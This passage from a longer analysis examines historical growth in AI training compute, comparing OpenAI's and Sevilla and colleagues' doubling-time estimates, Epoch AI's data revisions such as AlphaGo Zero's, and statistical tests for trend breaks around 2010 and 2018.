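Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, so in their bootstrap they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They used the same range for all periods, which looks optimistic for the early models, since OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude when estimating those.

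Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty. "Confident" means within a factor of three of the truth, "likely" within ten and "speculative" within about thirty. According to its changelog, these ranges have been 90% intervals since June 2024. A single label covers the compute, the number of weights and the size of the dataset, and reflects the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of a speculative record, because the compute estimate is based on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A thirtyfold range around the listed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

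Independent errors in the compute estimates, even large ones, barely affect a growth rate measured over six decades. If 19 models are evenly spaced over 58 years and each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of ten in either direction, the errors alone give the slope a standard error of about 0.008 orders of magnitude a year, compared with a slope of 0.17. Errors in the same direction do not average out like this.

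OpenAI published upper limits on training compute for several models that used little of it, including less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days for generative adversarial networks (GANs, 2014), an image-generation method, and less than 0.00045 for Word2Vec (2013), which represents words as lists of numbers. Converted to FLOP, these limits are 5.2 × 10¹⁷ and 3.9 × 10¹⁶, the same values that Epoch AI's list now gives as estimates. If the true figures are lower, the list overstates compute in those years and understates the growth that followed. Two entries out of 428 cannot move the trend much, but they could affect a line fitted to a dozen early models, so the notes on each model are worth checking for a fit that small.

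The dates contain errors too. When Epoch AI knows only the year of publication, it enters 1 July, which can be off by up to half a year. Models are also published an unknown time after they are trained.

### The thin record before 2010

Sevilla and colleagues had 19 models from 1952 to 2009, about one every three years, and 98 from 2010 to early 2022. Any claim about growth before the break depends on those 19 models.

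The early record has grown since. In June 2026 Epoch AI's database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward, or fewer than four a year before 2010 and about 200 a year since. Epoch AI calls its early coverage quite sparse and says it drew the entries from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Across the whole database, 38% of models have a compute estimate. At that rate about 80 of the early models would have one, but the true share may be quite different. An analyst can count the exact number in the downloadable file.

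The number of models from before 2010 affects the choice of test. Epoch AI now lists 428 notable models with compute estimates from 2010 onward, so the 15% rule would require at least 76 earlier ones. In 2024, it would have required at least 59.

The reasoning of Sevilla and colleagues implies that a fuller record would show a larger break than the published figures do. They expected new additions to be mostly less-cited papers, which tend to report experiments that used less compute. Adding them evenly across all periods would lower the trend lines without changing their slopes. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so the additions would cluster towards the end of each period. Before 2010, this would pull down the later part of the line and make the doubling time slightly longer. For recent years, they expected a larger share of ordinary models to shorten the average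 doubling time, because training compute grew more slowly for the very largest models in their data than for the rest.

The argument covers only missing models that used little compute. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that closed commercial systems are under-represented. If companies in the 1990s and 2000s trained large models without publishing them, growth before 2010 was faster than the record shows and the break was smaller. Nobody has estimated how many such systems there were.

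The recent record has similar gaps. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched benchmark rankings, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They confirmed 81 and found another 86 that might qualify, but the developers had not released enough detail to confirm it.

The mix of models has also changed. Epoch AI's database has slightly more vision models than language models for 2010 to 2018 (152 against 131), and more than three times as many language models as vision models since then (1,801 against 536). A shift between fields can therefore cause a bend in the combined series, so an analyst should also run the test within each field.

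### The revision of AlphaGo Zero

The largest known revision is to the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues cited a calculation that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a ratio of about 480. The revision came after April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues still named AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP.

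Epoch AI's changelog has no entry for this revision, but a calculation gives the likely reason. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, running its network 1,600 times before each move to look ahead. In the longer of two training runs, it played 29 million games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, assumes 211 moves a game, or 6.1 billion moves in total. DeepMind used positions from the finished games to update the network's weights, in 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each.

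The network had 80 main layers, each of which applied 256 filters of 3 × 3 points across the 19 × 19 board to 256 input channels. A forward pass therefore took 80 × 2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The two parts of training come to:

- **Self-play:** 6.1 billion moves × 1,600 forward passes × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP
- **Weight updates:** 3.1 million × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ = 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

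Epoch AI's current entry almost certainly leaves out self-play. It equals the figure for weight updates, while the self-play figure is in the range of the old estimates. Epoch AI's description of the compute field also mentions calculation from "backpropagation gradient updates", meaning weight updates.

The hardware also rules out 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations as the total. According to the cost analysis, an estimated 6,380 of Google's TPU chips generated the games for the shorter, three-day run. If that run had needed 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, each chip would have averaged 0.4 trillion operations a second, only a quarter of the peak speed of the GPUs that trained AlexNet.

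Either definition is defensible. Including self-play counts the computation DeepMind ran, while leaving it out treats AlphaGo Zero like AlexNet, whose training images already existed. But a break test needs one rule for every model, and the current list does not seem to follow one. Its entry for neural architecture search, which trains many candidate networks to find a good design, matches OpenAI's total for all 12,800 candidates. It also lists AlphaGo Lee, an earlier and weaker Go program, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, three times the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

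The choice changes well-known results. OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current figures for both models, the increase is about 1,400-fold, and the doubling time lengthens from 3.3 months to 5.8. Evidence for a slowdown after 2017 is just as sensitive to the choice, because AlphaGo Zero used to have the highest value in the series. Some analysts have avoided the problem by excluding AlphaGo Zero. Following earlier work, Epoch AI excluded both it and AlphaGo Master as outliers when comparing Chinese models with others. At their current values, the two are no longer far above other models of their time, so excluding them today removes two fairly ordinary points.

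## Training compute before and after 2010

OpenAI's 2018 analysis fitted one line to the training compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the Go programs of 2017. The chart gives the doubling time for this fit as 3.43 months. OpenAI's current text gives it as 3.4 months, and the original text gave it as 3.5, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress. By OpenAI's estimate, compute grew 300,000-fold over this period, whereas doubling every 18 months would have produced twelvefold growth.

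The claim of two eras rests on ten older results that OpenAI added in 2019, beginning with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. In those results, training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI drew error bars around individual points but gave no uncertainty interval for either growth rate.

OpenAI also saw no trace of the AI winters in the older points, but this carries little weight because a winter would have been hard to detect in the data. If compute had stopped growing for six years, then at a doubling time of two years the series would have ended up 0.9 orders of magnitude below its trend. That is within the error OpenAI allowed for the older points, and it had only about one of them for every five years.

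### The estimates of 2022

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with 117 models after removing outliers. They fitted separate log-linear lines before and after the assumed start of the deep learning era. The slopes in the table are converted from their doubling times.

| Window | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | OOMs a year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
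| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6–25.0 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.7 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. It rises with the length of the window even if the scatter stays the same, so the higher R² for the early models (0.77 over 58 years, against 0.70 for the later models) doesn't mean that they lie closer to their line. If the models in each window were evenly spaced in time, these values would imply a typical distance from the line of 1.7 OOMs (a factor of about 50) for the early models and about 1.5 OOMs for the later ones.

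The early rate is loosely consistent with Moore's law, since its interval includes both the 24-month version and the 18-month version that OpenAI used for comparison.

The regression table is the best source for these results, because figures elsewhere in the paper differ. Sevilla and colleagues give the early doubling time as roughly 20 months in their abstract, 21.3 in their tables and 18 in their conclusion. Their summary of results also gives a much wider interval for the later doubling time, 4.3 to 9.0 months. The line described in that row ends at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the trend's level in about 2015, so the row probably covers a shorter period than its label indicates. In a web summary, they write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but their fitted line rises from 1 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 60 million. The larger figure presumably compares a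 small early model with the largest recent one.

### How far apart are the two slopes?

The published intervals allow a rough test of whether the growth rates differ. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors. The ends of the early interval, doubling times of 16.2 and 31.3 months, correspond to slopes of 0.223 and 0.115 OOMs a year, so the early slope has a standard error of 0.108/3.92 = 0.027. The later interval runs from 0.583 to 0.723 OOMs a year, which gives a standard error of 0.036. The two fits share no models. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is √(0.027² + 0.036²) = 0.045. The difference is 0.475 OOMs a year, or between ten and eleven standard errors.

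The R² values provide a check that doesn't depend on the bootstrap. In a simple regression, the ratio of a slope to its standard error is √(R² × (*n* − 2)/(1 − R²)). This ratio is 7.5 for the early line and 15.0 for the later one, and the slopes then differ by 9.8 standard errors.

No reasonable correction removes a gap this large. Hansen's 1% critical value for a search over all dates corresponds to about 3.5 standard errors. That value doesn't strictly apply to trends, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion. Splitting at 2012 reduces the gap to eight standard errors, or about four with the doubtful interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months.

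Training compute grew faster after 2010 than before. The comparison doesn't show how the change happened, but it makes it implausible that log compute followed a quadratic curve from 1952 to 2022. To reproduce both slopes, the curve would need a quadratic coefficient of 0.475/70 = 0.0068 and an initial slope of −0.22 OOMs a year. Compute would then have fallen about 70-fold between 1952 and 1968 before starting to rise, which is hard to believe because computers were improving quickly in those years. Curves that accelerate mostly in later years, including hyperbolic ones, remain possible.

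### Why 2010?

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the field because no visible jump marked the transition. They point to early networks that rivalled AlexNet, a 2005 paper that described using GPUs for large-scale machine learning, and a 2008 paper that used GPUs to train support-vector machines, a rival method to neural networks. Some models from the early 2000s were at least as large as AlexNet. Deep networks set records on handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011, and another won a traffic-sign recognition contest before AlexNet won at ImageNet.

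Their case for 2010 rests on three claims: that training large models on GPUs was already common by then, that a few deep networks were already highly competitive, and that the date fits the adoption of deep learning in speech recognition. The speech evidence is the weakest support for 2010 in particular, because they date that shift to between 2009 and early 2012.

OpenAI contradicts the claim about GPUs, saying that its series begins in 2012 because using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before then. Both accounts may be right, since a handful of laboratories trained networks on GPUs in the late 2000s but most researchers did not. Which fact matters depends on whether the series is meant to follow leading models or ordinary ones, and a dataset of notable models includes both.

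If an analyst places the break in 2010 because deep learning arrived then, the matching dates are not evidence that deep learning caused the break.

The test with 2012 as the start is a limited check because only seven of the 117 models date from 2010 and 2011. Moving them across the cut was unlikely to change a line fitted to more than 90 models, though the early doubling time did shorten slightly, from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

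The levels of the fitted lines are better evidence of the break's date than their slopes, because the two lines should cross at the break. The early line of Sevilla and colleagues ends 2009 at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the later line starts 2010 at about 1 × 10¹⁵, five times higher. Extrapolated backwards, the lines converge by 0.475 OOMs a year, so they cross about a year and a half earlier, in mid-2008. If the data are split at 2012 instead, the early line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one starts at 1 × 10¹⁷. Those lines cross about three and a half years before the split, in 2008 or 2009. Leaving out the unusually large models of 2015 onward moves the crossing about a year later in both cases.

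This estimate is crude. With 19 evenly spaced models and a scatter of 1.7 OOMs, the height of the early line at the end of 2009 has a standard error of about 0.76 OOMs, or a factor of nearly six. That alone gives the crossing date a standard error of 1.6 years and a 95% interval of at least three years either way. The fivefold step at 2010 is also within the error, so the data are consistent with a change in slope either with no jump or with a moderate one.

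The date also depends on assumptions about hardware. When estimating compute from GPU time, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of peak speed, whereas OpenAI usually assumed 33%. If all the later estimates had been made this way, using OpenAI's figure would raise the later line by 0.52 OOMs and move the crossing about a year earlier. The true effect would be smaller because many of those estimates came from counting operations.

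Comparing models from 2010 to 2012 with the old trend is another way to examine the date of the break. The medians below come from the list Epoch AI now publishes, and the trend is the early trend line from Sevilla and colleagues, extended past 2009.

| Year | Models listed | Median training compute | Old trend at mid-year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 5 |
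| 2011 | 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 70 |
| 2012 | 8 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 550 |

The typical model of 2010 is within one standard error of the old trend line. The typical model of 2011, the year before AlexNet, is 1.9 OOMs above it, which is more than two standard errors. An image network published in July 2012 also used more compute than AlexNet, at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4.7 × 10¹⁷. This evidence favours 2010 or 2011 over 2012 as the date of the break, but the sample has only five models a year, and four of the five from 2011 came from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA. The people who compiled the list also knew which early models later turned out to matter, and those were mostly deep networks.

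### The robustness checks

Sevilla and colleagues ran several checks on their rates. The most informative uses only record-setting models, those that needed more compute than every model before them. Compute for the ten records from 1952 to 2009 doubled every 19.9 months (95% interval 14.4 to 30.4), and compute for the seven from 2009 to 2016 doubled every 7.2 months (3.1 to 11.9). The intervals don't overlap, so growth in record compute sped up too, although the later rate is based on only seven models. Sevilla and colleagues advise against regressions on records, which a few expensive projects can dominate.

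The early deep learning years alone also show the faster rate. Training compute across the 20 models from 2010 to 2016 doubled every 5.3 months (3.9 to 8.5). The speed-up therefore does not depend on the very large language models that came later, some of which have missing or disputed compute estimates.

Splitting the data by field tests whether the later rate is only an effect of researchers moving from one kind of model to another:

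| Field, 2009–2022 | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1–7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1–6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | no useful limits |
| Other fields combined | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8–8.2 |

Training compute for vision and for language each grew at about the overall rate, so a changing mix of the two cannot explain that rate. The slope for games could be anywhere from zero to 1.1 OOMs a year. All of these rates start in 2009, so they cannot show whether vision or language had its own break. The 19 early models are spread over every field and are too few to fit an earlier trend for each.

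As a check on data quality, the bootstrap of Sevilla and colleagues includes random errors of up to a factor of two. These errors have a standard deviation of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the early models scatter around their trend line ten times as widely, so the errors could hardly have changed the result.

A harsher test would use Epoch AI's widest error band, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives as a factor of 31 in either direction. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. If every early estimate had an independent error of that size on top of the existing scatter, the standard error of the early slope would rise from 0.027 to 0.030, and the gap between the early and later slopes would still be about ten standard errors.

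The published fits all exclude low outliers, so they don't show how including them would change the results. As a rough bound, adding back five models that lie two standard deviations below the later line, with dates one standard deviation after the average, would lower the later slope by about 0.04 OOMs a year and lengthen the doubling time from 5.6 to 6.0 months. This change in slope is about as large as the slope's standard error, but trivial compared with the difference between the slopes before and after 2010.

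### Why OpenAI found 3.4 months and Sevilla and colleagues 5.7

The two studies used the same methods to estimate compute, and their growth rates differ almost entirely because they covered different years. To show this, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the December 2017 game-playing program AlphaZero.

| Window | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Fitted line, start to end |
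|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² FLOP |

A later analysis with twice as many models found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months over the period OpenAI studied, close to OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months.

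The doubling time for the whole stretch is longer than for either half because compute drops between the two fitted lines. As the last column shows, the line for the first half ends at 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the second half starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The Go programs raised the end of the first line, and most models published afterwards were much smaller. A single line fitted to both halves therefore rises more slowly. The average slope of the halves is 0.89 OOMs a year. A drop of 1.3 OOMs in the middle of 9.4 years lowers the slope by about 1.5 × 1.3/9.4 = 0.21, leaving 0.68 and a doubling time of 5.3 months. This is near the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found, given that the models are not evenly spaced.

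They offer two explanations. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other, which they prefer, is that a group of very large models from big companies split off in late 2015, and OpenAI fitted one trend line to both groups. Without those large models, they get doubling times of 4.5 months before December 2017 and 4.2 months after it, so the ordinary models show no slowdown. However, they first classified models as large by eye and then found a threshold to match, so this result does not properly test their explanation.

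Both readings rely on the old estimates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI's much lower current figures would shrink the 2017 drop and make the trend before it less steep. Rerunning the comparison on current data should give a doubling time longer than 3.7 months for OpenAI's period and a smaller discrepancy.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure were biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. This criticism applies to forecasts that extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling time. The figure was about right for 2012 to 2017, based on the estimates available at the time.

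### The rate since 2010, brought up to date

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the fit in 2024 with 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024, and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). The estimate for the period since the 2022 study was 4.4 a year, but its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of new models were not enough to distinguish a steady trend from a sharp change.

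Epoch AI's current page, whose list of models runs to September 2025, gives two growth rates for training compute. The headline rate is 4.4 times a year. The results table gives 4.7, from a regression on 428 models, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2 and an R² of 0.60. Different parts of the page probably date from different updates, since it describes a database of over 2,700 models, a thousand fewer than Epoch AI now holds. The headline rate falls inside the table's interval, and the doubling times are close, at 5.6 and 5.4 months, but over ten years the difference compounds to a factor of almost two. The 4.7 figure is the better one to cite because it comes with an interval, a sample size and a stated method.

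Growth has been similar at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's July 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Replacing the 2022 estimate of the later growth rate with 4.7x a year strengthens the case that growth changed. The later slope becomes 0.67 OOMs a year, with a standard error of 0.025, and its gap from the early slope widens to between 13 and 14 standard errors. The early slope is still the 2022 estimate, because Epoch AI's regression excludes everything before 2010 and its page has no newer rate for the first six decades.

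### No published test estimates the date

Nobody appears to have published a formal test that estimates a break date from the full series since 1950. In 2024, Epoch AI fit models that estimate break dates, but only to data from 2010 onward, so they could not have placed a break at the start of the deep learning era. Epoch AI noted that growth "markedly changes" around 2010, but said this might reflect a smooth acceleration and left the question to later work.

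Sevilla and colleagues made their dataset public, and the search for a break date described by Andrews and Hansen would take an afternoon to run on it. Under the 15% trimming rule, the search could start only at the 18th of the 117 models, at the edge of the period in question. It could then return 2010 just because earlier dates were excluded, and the fitted lines cross in 2008 or 2009. Epoch AI's rule of at least ten models in each segment avoids this. The early models come about three years apart, so the tenth falls around 1980, and the search could test three decades of dates before 2010.

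## Later breaks in compute and the case for gradual acceleration

Training compute grew faster after 2010 than before, but a single break in 2010 is only one way to describe that. The growth rate may have changed again since, and analysts have proposed two later breaks, a jump by the largest models in late 2015 and a slowdown around 2018. The growth rate may also have risen gradually over many years, in which case no single date marks the break.

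### The large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues divide the record into three eras. The last, the large-scale era, begins in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The large-scale models needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the older trend would imply, which Sevilla and colleagues attribute to the bigger budgets of large companies. In their main results, the compute of 16 such models doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1), while the compute of ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months. On this account, the main trend continued through 2015, and a second group of models started above it and then grew more slowly in compute.

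They first picked the members of this group by eye, from a chart, and then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule uses a Z-score:

*Z* = (log compute of the model − average log compute of models from around the same time) / standard deviation of those models

They define "around the same time" as within a year and a half in the text, but as within two years in the note under the table of definitions. From 2016 on, they count a model as large-scale if its *Z* is at least 0.76.

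This kind of rule labels some models large-scale whether or not they form a separate group. In a normal distribution, 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average. To check how much the threshold matters, Sevilla and colleagues also tried 0.6 and 0.54. The last column of the table shows how many models would pass each threshold if all 83 came from a single normal distribution.

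| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest | Expected from a single group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.5) | 19 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.6) | 23 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 6.7 months (4.9–9.9) | 24 |

Sevilla and colleagues point out that the growth rates hardly depend on the threshold. But if the models formed two distinct groups, few should fall near the boundary, and lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds 12 models, about twice as many as a single bell-shaped group would have in that range. They also name 13 models, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group.

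The ordinary trend continues smoothly through 2016 partly because the rule removes large models only from that year on. The line for 2010 to 2016 includes all 20 models and ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the line for ordinary models after 2016 starts. If the large models stay in, the later line starts three times higher, at 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its doubling time is 6.7 months (4.9 to 10.0), compared with 5.3 months (3.9 to 8.5) for the earlier line. A threefold step is about one standard error for the end of a line through 20 models this scattered, so the data are compatible with a single group throughout.

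The 9.9-month doubling time is fragile for another reason. Compute doubled every 3.0 months across the seven large-scale models up to December 2017, and every 8.7 months across the 15 after that. The first fitted line ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the second starts at 1 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtyfold drop. The high point comes from the old estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI has since cut by a factor of several hundred. When Sevilla and colleagues left both out of the record-setting models, the doubling time for 2016 onward fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months of the preceding years.

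The jump mostly disappears in current figures. In the 2022 data, the line for record-setting models ended at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and resumed in the large-scale era at 1 × 10²¹ or more. Epoch AI now lists the first version of AlphaGo, from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about a quarter more than SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014. The record had already risen 25-fold between early September and December 2014.

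Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged most of these doubts. They wrote that the slower growth might be noise, that the data allow other interpretations, and that they were not confident in the distinction between large and regular models. They could not tell from outside the companies whether projects such as AlphaGo Zero, which by one estimate cost $35 million, continued a trend or departed from it. Later work has nevertheless adopted their date. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) takes 1 October 2015 as the start of the era and excludes earlier models, so its data cannot show whether anything changed then.

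Epoch AI itself dropped the definition in 2024 and now calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives compute growth of 3.7 times a year (3.4 to 4.0) and the new one gives 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7). Over a decade, that difference compounds to a factor of 36.

### Four shapes fitted to the data since 2010

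Epoch AI published the fullest comparison of possible trend shapes in 2024, along with its estimate of 4.1-fold annual growth. The table gives BIC scores for the four shapes Epoch fitted to log compute. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Shape | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Top ten language models, from June 2017 |
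|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 | 151.2 |
| Kink | 1358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 | 136.3 |
| Jump and change of slope | 1361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 | 135.7 |
| Hyperbola | 1354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 | 169.9 |

For notable models, the straight line has the best score, 6.2 points ahead of the kink. But Epoch AI's chi-squared test on the same fits gives a p-value of 0.011 for the kink, which would normally lead an analyst to reject the straight line.

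The chi-squared test and BIC disagree because they require different improvements in fit to justify extra parameters. Both measure this improvement as twice the gain in log-likelihood. The published scores imply that the kink improves the fit by 11.2 with three extra parameters. If the straight line is correct, three extra parameters improve the fit by more than 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the kink passes the chi-squared test. With 333 models, BIC requires an improvement of 5.8 per extra parameter, or 17.4 in total. The kink falls short of this by 6.2, so BIC favors the straight line.

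Both results need adjusting. The chi-squared test treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, although Epoch AI searched for the best date. Andrews's 1% critical value for one changing coefficient is 12.16 when the search skips the first and last 15% of the observations. The improvement of 11.2 falls just short of that, and the critical value would be somewhat higher for Epoch AI's search, which left out only ten models at each end. The 12.16 figure also does not strictly apply to trends. BIC may penalize the kinked line too heavily, because that line needs only two more numbers than a straight one, the date and the change in slope. Counting only those two would reduce the penalty to 11.6 and leave the two shapes practically tied.

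There is moderate evidence that the growth of notable models changed after 2010, but the data put almost no limits on when or by how much. The best estimate for the date of the break is December 2018, with an interval from November 2013 to October 2023. Estimated growth after the break is 5.6 times a year, with an interval from 3.9 to more than 100,000, because some bootstrap samples put the break so late that only a handful of models follow it. The kink beat the straight line in 42% of samples, and the hyperbola beat it in 24%. In cross-validation, all four shapes had nearly the same average squared error, between 3.24 and 3.28. The typical miss was therefore 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60, and that much scatter can hide a considerable change in slope.

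The possible change is toward faster growth for notable models. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, their training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year up to June 2020 and 4.1 a year over the whole period to May 2024. Training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year up to June 2020 but only 5.3 a year over the whole period.

### A slowdown around 2018

Claims of a slowdown at the frontier began soon after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, against about ten between 2015 and 2018. To stay on OpenAI's trend, a developer would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

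This count starts from AlphaGo Zero, and the revision changes it greatly. The largest run before 2018 on Epoch AI's current list is Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much, or between five and six doublings. On these figures, growth slowed rather than nearly stopped, though the estimate for the translation system is partly a guess.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested the claim statistically. Among models with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder, a kinked line with a slowdown scored 32 points better than a straight line on the Bayesian information criterion. Using the Akaike information criterion, a similar score with a lighter penalty for extra parameters, Lohn put the chance that the straight line was the better model at one in fifty million.

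The selection rule matters more than the odds. Lohn downloaded the data in November 2023, before the revision, when AlphaGo Zero was listed at 2 or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If it was in the sample, every later model needed at least 2 × 10²² FLOP to qualify, and no model on Epoch AI's current list reached that for almost two years. This would have left a gap in the sample after AlphaGo Zero, and a trend line through the remaining models would have had to bend. With the revised figure, three models on the list from 2018 and the first half of 2019 would qualify, including OpenAI's GPT-2.

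Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. Over these gaps, by Epoch AI's figures, compute grew roughly 700-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 50-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A developer that starts small and catches up with the field would produce the same pattern even if the field never slowed.

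Growth in training compute also slowed for language models as a whole. Among the ten largest at any time, it fell to about 5.0 times a year (3.1 to 7.3) around June 2020, when GPT-3 took the overall record. Epoch AI interprets this as language models catching up with the frontier and then growing at the same rate.

For frontier models of all kinds, Epoch AI's 2024 fits favour a break in every bootstrap sample. The estimated slowdown in compute growth depends on the shape of the break and on whether two Go programs are included. Epoch AI preferred to exclude them because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

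| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape | Break date | Growth a year after the break | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Straight line | none | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 0.74 |
| Included | Kink | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 – Jan 2018) | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 0.63 |
| Included | Jump and change of slope | June 2018 (Dec 2016 – Apr 2019) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) | 0.60 |
| Left out | Straight line | none | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 0.53 |
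| Left out | Kink | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 – Aug 2019) | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 0.51 |
| Left out | Jump and change of slope | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 – June 2020) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) | 0.54 |

(Epoch AI labels these intervals 90% in some places and 80% in others.)

For the straight line, growth "after the break" is growth over the whole period. The lowest and highest estimates of growth after the break are 3.3 and 4.8 times a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of 40 over a decade. Leaving out the Go programs cuts the kink's lead in BIC from 38 points to 21, which is still large, but the gain in prediction almost vanishes, since the error falls only from 0.53 to 0.51. The model with a jump predicts slightly worse than the straight line. If there was a jump, growth after 2018 could have been nearly as fast as the average for the whole period, and the slowdown would be mostly a one-off drop in level.

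Epoch AI checked that the result does not depend on using the top ten models. For every cut-off from five to twenty, a fit with a discontinuity beat the straight line by 38 to 53 BIC points. This check almost certainly included the Go programs, because its figure for the top ten, 40 points, is close to the 44 points with them and far from the 19 without, so it is unclear whether the break would survive removing these outliers at other cut-offs.

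Part of the slowdown may come from defining the frontier as the ten largest models. As the dataset includes more models, the top ten move from the middle of the distribution towards its upper edge, and the frontier grows faster than the field during this shift. Once the top ten are near the edge, the frontier and the field should grow at similar rates. Epoch AI's figures fit this pattern, with frontier compute growing 4.2 times a year after 2018 and compute for all notable models growing 4.1 times a year since 2010. Resampling equal numbers of models from each year would test this explanation.

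Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which Sevilla and colleagues had suggested as one cause of slower growth among large models, began too late to explain a break in 2018.

### The same break on revised figures

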